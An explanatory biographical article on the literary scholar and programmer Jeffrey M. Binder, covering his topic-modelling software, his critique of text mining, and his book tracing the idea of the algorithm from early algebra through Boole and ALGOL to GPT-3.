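# Jeffrey M. Binder: literary scholar, programmer and historian of the algorithm

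## Education, academic posts and work as a programmer

Jeffrey M. Binder is an American literary scholar and professional programmer who writes about the history of computation. The University of Chicago Press published his only book to date, *Language and the Rise of the Algorithm*, in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most readers will know him from that book or from the essay on ChatGPT he wrote for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* half a year later. His earlier work belongs to the digital humanities, which use computers to study literature, history and culture, or study computing by the methods of those fields. Binder has done both, often in the same project.

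An algorithm, in today's usual sense, is a step-by-step procedure that someone can carry out without judging what its symbols mean. For example, a clerk adding a column of figures on paper carries the one whether the figures count sheep or shillings. Binder's book traces how the word came to have this sense. Juan M. del Nido (2024), in a review titled *Language and the Rise of the Algorithm*, finds in the book a history of attempts both to maintain and to bridge the boundary between technical knowledge and everyday language.

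A language model is a program that has learned from a body of text to predict missing or following words. It can generate new text by predicting one word after another, which is how ChatGPT produces its replies. Binder explains in *The Artifice of AI* (2023) that ChatGPT works from patterns in a massive collection of writing, mostly from the internet.

Most public information about Binder's career comes from short profiles on university and journal websites, some of them badly out of date. *Jeffrey Binder*, a profile on the Commons site of the City University of New York (CUNY), still describes him as a PhD student, years after he took the degree. In it he writes, "I also sometimes do things with computers." It therefore matters when each profile was written, which in several cases can be inferred from a detail in the text.

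### English, mathematics and programming

Binder earned an A.B. in English literature, with a minor in mathematics, at Washington University in St. Louis, and then an M.A. in English at New York University. The CUNY Graduate Center's page *Binder, Jeffrey* lists both degrees without years. Its opening lines describe him as a graduate of the doctoral program, so they date from May 2018 or later. Most of the text must be older, because further down the page describes an article on Walt Whitman, published in September 2016, as forthcoming.

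Binder could program before he was a literary scholar, or at least before he was a doctoral student. *Jeffrey Binder*, a profile from CUNY's New Media Lab, where he worked during his doctorate, describes him as coming to the humanities "from a background in computer programming". It does not mention where he learned to program or whether he had done it for a living. None of the profiles mentions a degree in computer science, so his minor in mathematics is his only recorded formal technical training.

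His main collaborator in these years was Collin Jennings, a doctoral student in English at New York University, where Binder had taken his M.A. Together they built the Networked Corpus, a program that uses statistics to help readers navigate a text, and presented it at the Modern Language Association's 2014 convention. Two joint articles followed. Jennings received his PhD in 2015 and went on to Miami University in Ohio, where he taught and wrote on eighteenth-century British literature. Miami University's *Collin Jennings*, an archived profile from 2016 or later, describes a book in progress on the history of the "link", from the cross-references in Ephraim Chambers's *Cyclopædia* of 1728 to the verses that Ann Radcliffe placed at the start of chapters in her gothic novels.

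### Doctoral work in New York, 2014–2018

The profiles do not give the year Binder entered the doctoral program at the CUNY Graduate Center. The earliest firm date is February 2014, when he joined the New Media Lab as a graduate student researcher. He stayed until June 2018. According to the lab's page, much of his work related new digital technologies to their historical precedents, and his specialties were intellectual history, media studies, digital humanities and transatlantic Romanticism, the study of British and American writing of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries together.

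One of his two projects at the lab was the Distance Machine, a program that picks out words in a text that were unusual when it was written. He used it for his article on Whitman's technical vocabulary and for a 2017 conference paper on how eighteenth-century writers on both sides of the Atlantic represented land. The lab gave him its History and Public Health Award in June 2018, and the lab's page lists the Distance Machine beside the award.

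The other project, "Reading with Emotion in the Eighteenth Century", is less well known. Elocution manuals of that period taught people to show the right feeling when reading aloud and speaking in public. Binder studied the annotations in one eighteenth-century text about speaking with emotion alongside present-day techniques that score the emotional charge of words. The simplest of these techniques gives every word in a list a score, such as a high one for *delight* and a low one for *grief*, and averages the scores over a passage. Both practices label pieces of text by feeling, but the manual's labels were instructions for a speaker to carry out with voice and body, while a program calculates its scores from the words alone.

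The modern side of the comparison was the debate over how emotion spreads on social media. Binder tends to set up problems this way, by taking a computational technique that looks new and finding people who did something close to it by hand two or three centuries ago. It is hard to tell how far he got with the comparison, because none of his known publications is about elocution.

Debates in the Digital Humanities' *Contributors* (2016) lists Binder as a PhD student who also teaches literature at Hunter College, a CUNY college in Manhattan. The Graduate Center's page also mentions Hunter in the present tense, but that part of the page dates from 2016 or earlier, so it isn't evidence that he taught there after his doctorate. Neither source names his courses or gives the years he started and stopped teaching there.

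Binder received his Ph.D. in English in May 2018. His advisor was Alexander Schlutz, and the other committee members were Matthew K. Gold and Joshua Wilner. Gold was then associate professor of English and digital humanities at the Graduate Center, and he edited the *Debates in the Digital Humanities* series with Lauren F. Klein. The 2016 volume included "Alien Reading", Binder's critique of text mining, which is the use of statistics to find patterns in large collections of text. Binder's dissertation, which uses no text mining, is a history of what people thought about algorithms in the three centuries before the modern computer. Its title gives the span as 1605 to 1862.

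### Penn State, from 2018

Binder went from New York to the Center for Humanities and Information at Pennsylvania State University. Eric Hayot, a professor of comparative literature, founded and directed the center. From 2015 it supported research on how information helps produce social meaning and value, "from the orality-literacy transition to the new digital media", and each year it brought together visiting scholars, graduate students and Penn State faculty. In 2025 it became part of the university's Humanities Institute.

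The Penn State Humanities Institute's *Previous CHI Scholars in Residence* lists Binder as a visiting fellow in four successive yearly groups. A historian in the preceding group writes of moving to the University of Missouri in fall 2018, so that group dates from 2017–18 and Binder's four run from 2018–19 to 2021–22.

The terms of Binder's visiting fellowship were probably close to those in the center's 2018–19 call for applications, preserved on the funding site Fundit as *Center for Humanities and Information Junior Fellowships*. The center wanted up to two postdoctoral fellows to start in fall 2018. Applicants needed a PhD by July 31, 2018 and a record of peer-reviewed work. Fellows would receive a $50,000 salary, benefits and research funds. They would teach one course a year, live near the University Park campus and take part in the center's colloquia. The center was especially interested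 in applicants whose research engaged the digital humanities, or who wanted to teach a course on the history and theory of information.

This describes Binder closely. He had finished in May 2018, already had several articles in print, and worked on exactly these subjects. But his name does not appear in the call, and the fellowships it advertised were renewable for up to three years, while he stayed for four. The center may have extended his term, or his post may have had somewhat different conditions from the start.

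Other fellows had related interests. Jocelyn Rodal, also a visiting fellow in 2018–19, was writing a book about mathematics and literary modernism. Maxwell Larson, a doctoral student with a fellowship the same year, was tracing the relations between literary criticism and computational text analysis back to the 1940s to understand why people think of the two as divided. His question is close to the one behind Binder's dissertation, although the dissertation covers a period that ended long before the 1940s. We can only guess whether Binder and Larson influenced each other.

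Binder worked on his book during the fellowship years. *Jeffrey Binder*, a profile written around 2020 by the Penn State Humanities Institute, describes the book as a history of the idea of the algorithm from the 1500s to machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. His dissertation had stopped in 1862, so the new plan added the whole history of the electronic computer. The profile also credits him with "numerous software experiments", some in text analysis and some in artistic uses of artificial intelligence, at least two years before ChatGPT made machine-written poems common.

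By late 2022 his title had changed to affiliate fellow of the center. The complete review's *Language and the Rise of the Algorithm*, a book review of November 30, 2022, uses that title, as does the author's note to his ChatGPT essay in May 2023. The change must have come after the academic year 2021–22, his last as a visiting fellow, but the exact date is not on record, and neither is what the new title involved. He is not listed among the scholars in residence after 2021–22, which suggests a looser tie than before, probably without the teaching and the duty to live nearby. It is also unclear whether the affiliation continued after the center moved into the Humanities Institute in 2025.

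### Work as a programmer

The author's note of May 2023 is also the clearest statement of Binder's other occupation, describing him as "a professional programmer with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity". In the essay, he calls himself a programmer when explaining why a seventeenth-century method for composing Latin verse looks to him like an algorithm.

In May 2024, his profile on GitHub (jeffbinder), a site where programmers store and share code, listed him in New York and read, "I develop NLP software and write about the history of computation." NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including language models, search engines and translation programs. His programming and his scholarship therefore share a subject, which was less obvious from the previous year's description, "machine learning and cybersecurity."

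The code on his profile is both scholarly and playful. It includes a program that rewrites poems with a neural network, a working version of the Latin verse method, and the Distance Machine. The profile also has materials for a workshop called "Implementing Historical Algorithms", whose title suggests that he has taught others to turn old procedures into programs that run, as he does himself.

Much less is known about his paid work. The profiles give no employer, job title or starting date, so it is unclear which products he has worked on, or whether he programmed for pay while he was a doctoral student or a fellow. The dates would fit a move into full-time programming around 2022, when the residential fellowship ended. But the lab's remark about his background suggests earlier experience, so he may have returned to work he had done before. The latest of these descriptions is the GitHub profile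 of May 2024, and his position in 2025 and 2026 is not known.

### Main publications

The list below is missing one title. Penn State's profile of Binder, from around 2020, lists an article in *Media, Culture and Society* but gives only the journal's name, so the article's title and exact year are uncertain.

- **May 2014:** "Visibility and Meaning in Topic Models and Eighteenth-Century Subject Indexes", with Collin Jennings, in *Literary and Linguistic Computing*.
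- **Spring 2016:** "'A Scientifical View of the Whole': Adam Smith, Indexing, and Technologies of Abstraction", with Collin Jennings, in *ELH* (*English Literary History*).
- **2016:** "Alien Reading: Text Mining, Language Standardization, and the Humanities", a chapter in *Debates in the Digital Humanities 2016*.
- **September 2016:** "'The General Practice of the Nation'", on Whitman's language and the use of computer searches in archives of nineteenth-century writing, in *American Literature*.
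- **May 2018:** "Symbols Purely Mechanical: Language, Modernity, and the Rise of the Algorithm, 1605–1862", doctoral dissertation, CUNY Graduate Center.
- **About 2020 or earlier:** the article in *Media, Culture and Society*.
- **Summer 2020:** "Romantic Disciplinarity and the Rise of the Algorithm", in *Critical Inquiry*.
- **November 2022:** *Language and the Rise of the Algorithm*, University of Chicago Press.
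- **May 2023:** "The Artifice of AI: Why Machine-Generated Text Seems So Fake", in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*.

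## Software for reading texts, and a critique of text mining

Binder and Jennings built the Networked Corpus on a topic model, a statistical model that treats each text as a mixture of "topics" and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Binder later published a critique of topic modeling and similar methods. He had worked with topic models for several years by then, and many of his objections depend on the details of how they work.

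### How a topic model works

Most humanists who use topic models use Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which the computer scientists David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. In *Alien Reading*, Binder (2016) explains LDA by imagining a writer who first picks a mixture of topics, say 70% fishing and 30% economics. (The Dirichlet distribution in the name sets how likely each mixture is.) For each word, the writer draws a topic at random in those proportions, then a word at random from that topic's table of probabilities.

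Nobody writes like this, but the fiction gives a simple formula. The probability of a word in a text is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's share in the text times the word's probability in that topic:

P(word in text) = Σ (topic's share in text) × (word's probability in topic)

Suppose *net* has a probability of 0.004 in the fishing topic and 0.001 in the economics topic, where it appears in phrases like "net profit". Its probability in the text is then 0.70 × 0.004 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.0031, or about three words in a thousand.

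The program estimates both the topics' word tables and each text's mixture of topics from the texts alone. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them over hundreds or thousands of rounds, so the results differ slightly from one run to the next. It counts how often each word occurs in each text and ignores word order, so "dog bites man" gives the same counts as "man bites dog".

Binder tried this on David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, using a program called MALLET. One topic began "passions passion pleasure person love pride object hatred humility", which a reader of Hume could easily label. But two other topics each had both *idea* and *mind* among their top words, and it is hard to think of labels that would distinguish them.

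### Links without headings

Computer scientists meant LDA to help people find things in large collections. Benjamin Schmidt's article *Words Alone* compares its topics to library subject headings, which readers can scan to choose which documents to open. Somebody has to name the topics before readers can use them this way. Binder and Jennings object, in an online account of their project, that a topic almost always contains words that its name can't account for.

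Jennings and Binder therefore left the topics unnamed. *Eighteenth- and Twenty-First-Century Genres of Topical Knowledge*, their conference paper of July 2013, describes the design. Their program turns a collection of texts and MALLET's output into a set of web pages. An asterisk in the margin marks any passage where a topic is much more concentrated than in the text as a whole. Clicking on it opens a box of links to other passages where the same topic is strong. Readers can go from passage to passage without knowing what the topics are or whether they mean anything.

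The Networked Corpus was for someone who reads until a marked passage catches their interest, whereas a search engine or an index works best for someone who already knows what to look for. It was modeled on readers' old habit of noting in the margins of a book where else a theme came up.

A reader can request an explanation of why two passages are linked. The program then lists the topic's main words, highlights the words on the page that the model attributes to that topic, and draws a graph down the margin showing how the topic's density varies through the text. This helps the reader spot a bad link, such as one that rests on a single repeated word.

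### Adam Smith's index

Binder and Jennings compared a topic model of a book with its subject index, the list of headings and page numbers at the back. An index is also a kind of model of a book's contents, made by a person. They chose the index to the 1784 edition of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, which is unusually detailed. The first edition, in 1776, had no index, and Smith's friend Hugh Blair wrote to him that year urging him to add one, along with a syllabus, to give a "Scientifical View of the Whole System". Topic models usually do badly on a single book, but this one suited them because Smith often switches between subjects that have their own vocabularies.

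A topic has a share of every page, between 0 and 1, while an index heading either lists a page or doesn't. To compare a topic with a heading, Binder and Jennings used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). They ranked the pages once by the topic's share and once by the index, placing every page listed under the heading above every page not listed.

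They trained 40 models for each number of topics from 5 to 60, 2,240 in all, to decide how many topics to use. For each model, they counted the index headings that had a correlation of at least 0.25 with some topic. The count rose little beyond 40 topics, so they used a 40-topic model for the comparison. This gave the topic model a good chance of agreeing with the index, which makes the remaining disagreements more interesting.

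Even the best correlations between topics and index headings were generally around 0.35, and Binder and Jennings concluded that the topic model was not very good at predicting where a page would appear in the index. Still, many of the matches made sense. For example, a topic that began "wages labour common workmen employments" correlated best with the heading "Labour".

The match may be closer than 0.35 suggests. Neither the small made-up example below nor the limit that follows it comes from Binder and Jennings. A book has five pages, on which a topic has shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and a heading lists pages 1 and 3. Ranking the pages by share, starting from the lowest, gives them ranks of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The heading only sorts the pages into two groups, so the pages within each group tie. Tied pages usually get the average of the ranks they take up, which is 4.5 for pages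 1 and 3, and 2 for the other three. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.58.

If the heading lists pages 1 and 2 instead, where the topic is strongest, it fits the topic as well as any heading could. The correlation is still only 0.87, because the topic ranks the pages within each group and the heading does not.

This limit is lower for headings that list few pages. In a long book, the correlation for a heading that lists a fraction p of the pages can be at most the square root of 3p(1 − p). If p is 5%, the limit is about 0.38, so a correlation of 0.35 is close to it. If p is 20%, the limit is about 0.69, and 0.35 is only about half of it. A heading that lists fewer than about 2% of the pages could not reach 0.25, so it would not count as a match however well a topic fitted it.

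All of this assumes that the code averaged tied ranks, which is uncertain because Binder and Jennings do not explain how they treated ties. They also write of a "perfect correlation" when every listed page has a higher share than every unlisted one, but with averaged ranks the correlation in that case would be below 1.

Jennings and Binder cared less about the score than about the pages where the index and the topic model disagreed. They made a special version of the Networked Corpus that shows the two side by side and lists the pages where a heading and its matching topic coincide and where they don't. From these pages, they argue that the topic model picks up rhetorical moves that the index has no place for. An index might list a page under "Corn", but it would be unlikely to list one under "conceding a point to an opponent". However, the topic model can't be considered exhaustive, as Scottish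 writers of Smith's time wanted their systems to be.

Scholars who use topic models often find a pattern and then explain it by what they already believed about the period, which is circular. Binder and Jennings admit that they have not solved this problem. They compare the topic model with a second model, one from the past, and interpret the differences between the two rather than the output of one. They add that their code has few other uses, because they wrote it to question existing tools, including the printed index, and not to make a new one.

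*Visibility and meaning in topic models and 18th-century subject indexes* (Binder and Jennings, 2014) makes the comparison in seven pages. The title of Binder and Jennings's 2016 article comes from Blair's letter.

Ballandonne and Cersosimo (2023), in *Towards a "Text as Data" Approach in the History of Economics*, list the 2016 article among a handful of studies of special interest for their own statistical reading of Smith. Jennings has since extended the method in *Enlightenment Links*. The earlier project derived its topic model from *The Wealth of Nations* itself, while Jennings compares the pages gathered under an index entry with the way words tended to occur together in eighteenth-century print at large. This is a better test of whether an index followed the common associations of its time or made new ones. He finds a tension in Smith's book between passages that narrate events in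 chronological order and an index that files events under timeless principles.

### The Distance Machine and Whitman

Binder's next program, the Distance Machine, compares a text with the language of its time. Binder explains in *The Distance Machine* that it uses Google's Ngrams data, which record how often words appear in scanned books from each year. A statistical model uses these data to estimate when a word came into common use, like *computer*, or dropped out of it, like *thou*. The program displays a text in the web browser and marks the words that were unusual at a chosen date.

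Some of these words are archaic, and a modern reader would notice them anyway. The more useful ones were rare or specialized when the text was new but have since become ordinary, so a reader today passes over them. Since a frequency count can't show why a word was unusual, the program can also display entries from dictionaries of the nineteenth century and later, and highlight words labeled "vulgar" or "improper" in a particular dictionary.

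Binder's 2016 article examines the technical vocabulary of Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*, a subject that suits the method well. A term that belonged to one trade or science in the 1850s may be everyday English now, so a line containing it will seem plainer than it did to Whitman's first readers.

Karlin (2017), in *Spotlight*, presents Binder's work on the word *location* in the writings of Thomas Jefferson. Binder argues that the word, which seems neutral today, was politically charged in the eighteenth century because it belonged to a way of thinking that defines places by laying a grid over the land. Edmund Burke attacked this approach when the French used it to redraw their administrative divisions, saying that they were treating their own country as a conquered one. This approach prevailed, and the word stopped sounding political. Binder worries that modern readers, whose own language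 comes partly from the winning side of such disputes, will favor that side without realizing it.

The program's results depend on its data, however. The literary scholar Ted Underwood has pointed out that nobody really knows which genres make up the Google collection, or how their proportions change over time. If the collection held more engineering manuals from one decade than from the last, a technical term could seem to enter common use when only the mix of books had changed. The Distance Machine can also use other collections, including the public part of Early English Books Online, which gives some check on this problem. But a marked word is still only a hint, and Binder's argument about *location* also depended on his reading of Burke and Jefferson.

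### "Alien Reading"

Binder's 2016 chapter "Alien Reading" is about the assumptions scholars adopt when they borrow text-mining software. Binder starts with the texts computer scientists used to develop it. Latent Semantic Indexing, a 1990 forerunner of LDA, found its topics by a more or less arbitrary procedure that happened to give reasonable results on a set of information science abstracts. The examples in the 2003 paper on LDA came from newswire stories, and Blei's later examples came from *Science*, the *Yale Law Journal* and the *New York Times*. Nearly all of this is prose in standard spelling, written mainly to inform.

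Binder also points to military and financial interest in mining such texts. This link is looser, because the best-known project he describes mostly used methods other than the ones humanists adopted. The US defense research agency DARPA funded that project in 1996–97 to detect events such as elections and volcanic eruptions in news feeds.

Binder grants that LDA works reasonably well on nineteenth-century novels and on literary criticism, but he thinks the early examples suited it because it assumes that the topic of a text determines its words in a uniform way. Scientific prose comes close to this, because each field has its own vocabulary and expects its writers to stick to it. Lisa Marie Rhody, who had made a topic model of a collection of poems, attributed the difference between poetry and science to figurative language. Binder disagrees. "Root cause" is arguably a metaphor, but engineers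 repeat it constantly in their abstracts and physicists rarely use it, so it helps a topic model to tell the two fields apart. Rhody's own results fit his explanation, since one of her topics, with *death*, *life* and *heart* at the top, reflected the conventional language of elegy.

Binder argues that text mining works best on writing shaped by a historical push for uniform prose, and so tends to favor the standard at the expense of everything else. Early modern teachers of rhetoric had admired *copia*, the skill of saying the same thing in many different ways. In the later seventeenth century, John Locke and others came to see shifting words as an obstacle to clear thought, and the dictionaries that followed drew a sharper line between standard and nonstandard usage.

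He finds the clearest evidence in a 100-topic model that Matthew Wilkens made of the Wright American Fiction collection of nineteenth-century novels. One topic begins "uv wuz ez hev wich hed sed", the comic spellings that humorists gave to rustic characters. Another mixes words about slavery with *dat* and *dey*, which some novelists used to represent African American speech. Because *wuz* and *was* are different strings of letters, the program counts them as unrelated words, and the odd spellings appear together often enough to form their own topic.

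Someone who then traces a theme such as religion through the other 98 topics will miss part of what these characters say. The novelists had already set the characters apart by spelling their speech differently, and the topic model separates them again. Conventionally spelled words in the same speech can still count toward other themes, because LDA assigns topics word by word. Correcting the spelling beforehand would allow the remaining words to count too, but it would turn the dialect into standard English.

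Topic models also merge different uses of the same word. Matthew Jockers, in his book *Macroanalysis*, found *stream* in a topic alongside *indian*, *chief* and *warriors*, and concluded that it meant a body of flowing water. Binder replies that *stream* in a topic is an entry in a table of probabilities, which summarizes many uses of the word rather than being one itself. Some of those uses may well be figurative. In the HathiTrust digital library he found 329 results for "stream of settlers" in texts that also mention Indians, from at least thirty books. He did not show that any of these were in Jockers's collection, and Jockers may be right about most uses of the word there. But settling the question would require going back to the sentences, because the topic doesn't show how the word was used in them.

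Ballandonne and Cersosimo's study of Smith came after Binder's critique, but it contains a good example of the general problem. Analysts often begin by deleting very common words like *the* and *we*, which reveal little about a text's subject. Ballandonne and Cersosimo kept them in one of their tests and found that *we*, *our* and *us* were among the words that most set *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* apart from *The Wealth of Nations*. Deleting them would have removed one of the main differences in style between the two books.

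### Underwood's case for modelling

Underwood (2014) agrees with Binder about much of this but draws a different conclusion. In *Theorizing Research Practices We Forgot to Theorize Twenty Years Ago*, he argues that humanists have depended on statistics ever since they took up keyword searching in digital archives, and that they have missed this because they think of algorithms as arbitrary tools. If he is right, nobody who uses a digital archive can avoid text mining, and it seems better to use a model one has chosen and can inspect than one hidden behind a search box.

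Statistical models can also reveal things the scholar was not looking for. Underwood praises a study of nineteenth-century novels by Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac for this reason. They looked for words that tended to occur together in the novels and followed those groups over time, rather than starting from an idea like "individualism" and picking words to fit it. In *bayesian topic modeling*, Underwood describes a topic model of *PMLA*, a leading journal of literary studies, which he hoped would complicate literary scholars' accounts of their own discipline.

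Binder accepts the point about search engines and uses it to argue that English departments should experiment with text mining, but he disagrees with Underwood about the purpose of these experiments. He wants scholars to run the programs without accepting the thinking behind them, and to look for the places where the programs handle words least like a person would. He calls this "alien" reading. One way to do it is to generate prose with a statistical model, since the model's failures are easier to notice in a bad novel than in a table. He describes the goal as "the Tristram Shandy to information science's Essay concerning Human Understanding". Among other things, Laurence Sterne's comic novel makes fun of Locke's wish to fix the meanings of words.

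On the evidence in the chapter, Underwood has the stronger case on one part of this argument. Binder shows how a bias could enter a scholar's results, but he does not measure how often it does or how much it changes them. Finding out would require building and testing models. He is wary of the usual test, in which researchers compare a program's output with a "gold standard" of correct answers, because it assumes that the right answer exists in advance. That objection is fair when the question is what a novel is about, but it leaves humanists without an obvious way to tell a good topic model from a bad one. *Topic models do not model topics*, a later critique of the method, makes the related complaint that results face an immediate outside check in the applied fields for which topic modelling was first developed, while humanists often call theirs "exploratory" and take them no further.

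Binder does not think experiments are enough. An experiment with a garbled novel can show that a program handles language strangely, but not where the program's assumptions came from or whose interests they serve. To explain those, he calls for a history of the institutions that built the software and a much longer history of ideas about language, philosophy, communication and the organization of work.

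## From the dissertation to Language and the Rise of the Algorithm

Binder's 2018 dissertation, "Symbols Purely Mechanical", was his first attempt at that longer history. He took up one part of its argument in a 2020 article and extended the history to machine learning in his 2022 book, *Language and the Rise of the Algorithm*.

### The "meaning problem"

The dissertation starts from a difficulty Binder knew from his own software. The literary scholar Alan Liu wrote in 2013 that the digital humanities have a "meaning problem", because computed results are hard to reconcile with interpretation. Liu's main example was the study by Heuser and Le-Khac that Underwood praised. They found that words for abstract values, such as *modesty* and *virtue*, became rarer in British novels over the nineteenth century. Counting words can't establish whether this decline happened because moral attitudes had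 changed or because novelists had found other ways to describe people.

Some media scholars had the reverse worry. The German theorist Friedrich Kittler questioned whether interpretation, the usual method of the humanities, was useful for understanding computers.

It is tempting to think that this gap has always existed, since machines calculate and people interpret. Binder argues that it came from assumptions about historical change that formed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He sorts the thinking of the period into three traditions:

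- **Providence.** In the mid-seventeenth century, many thinkers held that God had guaranteed the fit between symbols and meanings. The right system of symbols could then represent any field of knowledge, including poetry, without being arbitrary.
- **Education.** From the last decades of that century to about 1800, the most influential view was that no such fit existed in advance. People would have to create it by changing the way they thought.
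- **Separation.** From the Romantic period on, people came to see algorithms and culture as working independently of each other. Binder thinks most of us still do.

The dissertation's starting date, 1605, is the year Francis Bacon published *The Advancement of Learning*. The New Media Lab's profile of Binder links the dissertation to Bacon's followers, who tried to combat the uncertainty of words. According to the profile, the relation between algorithms and everyday language was a political as well as a philosophical question in the Enlightenment.

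Binder dislikes one consequence of this separation. People think of culture as the product of collective habits that no individual controls, but of technical details as something an engineer can change at will. For example, nobody can decide what English speakers mean by *friend*, yet a social network can make the word mean an entry in its database, and its users get used to it. Binder thinks this is why the idea of progress keeps returning in discussions of digital technology. He compares computers to the Modernist avant-garde, since both are allowed to break with established meanings and lead culture somewhere new.

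He proposes two alternatives to this arrangement, which he calls technocratic. One is a "philology of algorithms". Philologists study old texts by recovering the language and circumstances of the people who wrote them, and Binder wants to return algorithms to their historical context in a similar way. The other is a poetic approach to computation that welcomes mismatches between algorithm and meaning. "Alien Reading" had already recommended something similar to users of topic models.

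### Condorcet, Wordsworth and Boole

"Romantic Disciplinarity and the Rise of the Algorithm", Binder's 2020 article in *Critical Inquiry*, narrows the argument to the start of the separation and three writers. Binder argues that mathematicians and humanists made a series of decisions in the first half of the nineteenth century about which human activities algorithms would cover. He thinks they could have decided otherwise.

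The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician, represents the older way of thinking. During the French Revolution he tried to turn algebra into a universal language of signs meant to express all knowledge unambiguously.

Binder thinks William Wordsworth, who has a reputation as a critic of science, was actually criticizing political projects like Condorcet's that sought to replace people's existing ways of thinking with scientific rationality. Wordsworth's 1802 preface to *Lyrical Ballads* fits this reading quite well. He writes there that poets will gladly take up the discoveries of chemists and botanists once these are a familiar part of people's lives.

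The last of the three is George Boole, the English mathematician whose system of logic later became the basis of digital electronics. In Boole's algebra a letter stands for a class of things, so *x* might stand for all sonnets. Multiplying two letters gives the class of things that belong to both. The number 1 stands for everything and 0 for nothing, so 1 − *y* stands for everything outside the class *y*.

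"All X are Y" then becomes x(1 − y) = 0, because nothing is both an X and not a Y. The rest is ordinary algebra:

1. Multiplying out x(1 − y) = 0 gives x − xy = 0, so x = xy.
2. In the same way, "all Y are Z" gives y = yz.
3. Putting yz in place of y in the first result gives x = x(yz), which is the same as (xy)z.
4. Since xy = x, this leaves x = xz, or "all X are Z".

If X is sonnets, Y is poems and Z is texts, the result means that all sonnets are texts. But nobody has to know what the letters stand for to get from the first line to the last, and the same steps work for bats, mammals and animals. Boole also let the letters stand for the times at which statements are true. The same four steps then prove that if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z.

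Binder thinks Boole succeeded where Condorcet had failed because Romantic ideas about culture allowed Boole to treat mathematical reasoning as mechanical while believing that meanings develop organically. Condorcet's plan needed people to change what they meant by their words, whereas Boole's algebra only needs each letter to keep one meaning during a calculation. Binder sees the same division between mechanical reasoning and organic meaning in the way people use computers today.

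This may well explain how Boole could be content with a logic that leaves ordinary language alone, but it explains less convincingly why his plan succeeded and Condorcet's failed. Condorcet had attempted something much bigger, a language for all the sciences. He died in prison in March 1794, and his essay on the language stayed unpublished until 1954, so his contemporaries had little chance to try it. Boole's success also came late. He published his system in 1847 and expanded it in 1854, but Claude Shannon, then a master's student, didn't show how to use it to design switching circuits until 1937. Engineers after Shannon had practical reasons to use Boole's algebra, whatever they thought about culture.

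### From word problems to ALGOL

Binder opens *Language and the Rise of the Algorithm* with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and then goes back about five centuries. He examines four schemes of universal computation, asking throughout where to draw the line between the rules of a calculation and the work of making a system comprehensible to people.

The first chapter gives background on the algebra of the 1500s, which was done largely in words. The tradition went back to al-Khwārizmī, the ninth-century mathematician in Baghdad whose name gave us the word *algorithm*. One of his problems is to find a number whose square, added to ten times the number, makes 39. His solution is a recipe: halve the ten to get 5, multiply that by itself to get 25, add the 39 to get 64, take the square root, which is 8, and subtract the 5 to get the answer, 3.

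Del Nido notes that people used such rules for practical work like calculating taxes and inheritances, and that algebra did not yet count as part of mathematics proper. In 1591 the French mathematician François Viète began to use letters for the known quantities as well as the unknown one. In modern notation, the rule for solving x² + bx = c becomes x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2, which covers every problem of this kind.

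Leibniz wanted to replace ordinary language with a language of symbols, in ethics and metaphysics as well as in mathematics, so that two opponents could settle a dispute by calculating. In one version, from 1679, he gave each simple concept a number and multiplied the numbers to make compound concepts. If *animal* is 2 and *rational* is 3, then *man*, defined as a rational animal, is 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. This only works if everyone already agrees that man is a rational animal. Leibniz thought people could agree because God had placed the basic ideas in every mind. John Locke held that knowledge comes from the senses, so people have to agree among themselves on what their words mean. Del Nido reports that Locke's view won in Binder's account.

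**Condorcet** shared Leibniz's view that everyday languages get in the way, but he thought people had to learn universal ideas rather than discover them in their own minds. Students would learn each sign together with the thing it stood for, as they do in algebra. He wanted everyone to learn the signs partly because a scientific language known only to the educated, as Latin had been, would divide society into two classes. This left open whether the learned or the people at large should decide what words mean. The same chapter covers the "Demonstrator", a reasoning machine invented by the English politician Earl Stanhope, which used sliding panels to draw conclusions. If eight of ten books are in French and six of the ten are novels, the panels overlap by four, so at least four of the books are French novels. Del Nido notes that by 1818 an obituary of Stanhope had already made the point that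 technical solutions to non-technical problems tend to repeat their makers' biases.

Boole left ordinary language as it was. In his method, a logician translates English sentences into equations, works on the equations, and translates the result back into English. The intermediate equations need not mean anything. Boole's rule was to add two classes only if they had no members in common, but he was willing to break it mid-calculation as long as the last line made sense. Later mathematicians went further and judged a system of axioms by whether it was consistent, regardless of what its terms referred to. Del Nido summarizes the outcome as symbols being used alongside everyday language instead of replacing it.

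**ALGOL**, short for "algorithmic language", is a programming language that an American and European committee began designing in 1958. Its programs are full of English words, but under the official report of 1960 these words don't carry their English meaning. Words such as *begin* and *if* count as single symbols, unrelated to the letters that spell them. The names that programmers choose for variables have no inherent meaning either, so a program that calculates *wages* would run just as well if the programmer had named the variable *turnips*. Programmers can explain their code in plain English in a "comment", which the computer skips.

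Orthofer, reviewing the book for the complete review, quotes Binder's observation that computer scientists in the early 1960s used *algorithm* and *program* as synonyms. By the 1980s, *algorithm* had come to mean something more abstract, a procedure considered apart from any particular program and from any interpretation of what it was about.

### Machine learning and the "levee"

Binder argues that machine learning no longer fits this twentieth-century definition, because machines now tune the algorithms on data, and that data increasingly consists of words. In his introduction, he calls the idea of the algorithm "a levee holding back the social complexity of language" and says it is about to break.

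A computer running an ALGOL program skips the plain English in the comments, but GPT-3 takes plain English as its input, and an ordinary rewording can change the result. The model's parameters come from what millions of people have written, including their disagreements about what words mean.

In another sense, computation is still separate from meaning. A computer running GPT-3 multiplies and adds numbers by fixed rules that don't depend on what the numbers mean, so a language model in use is still an algorithm by the ordinary definition. The change is in how people make and understand such systems. Nobody wrote down the rule that leads GPT-3 from a given question to a given answer, and somebody has to read the answer as language to judge whether it is any good.

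### What changed between the dissertation and the book

Leibniz, Condorcet and Boole all worked within the dissertation's dates, 1605 to 1862. The book's last chapter and coda, which take up 64 of its 226 pages, continue the story well past 1862 to ALGOL and machine learning. The chapter on early algebra also goes back before 1605.

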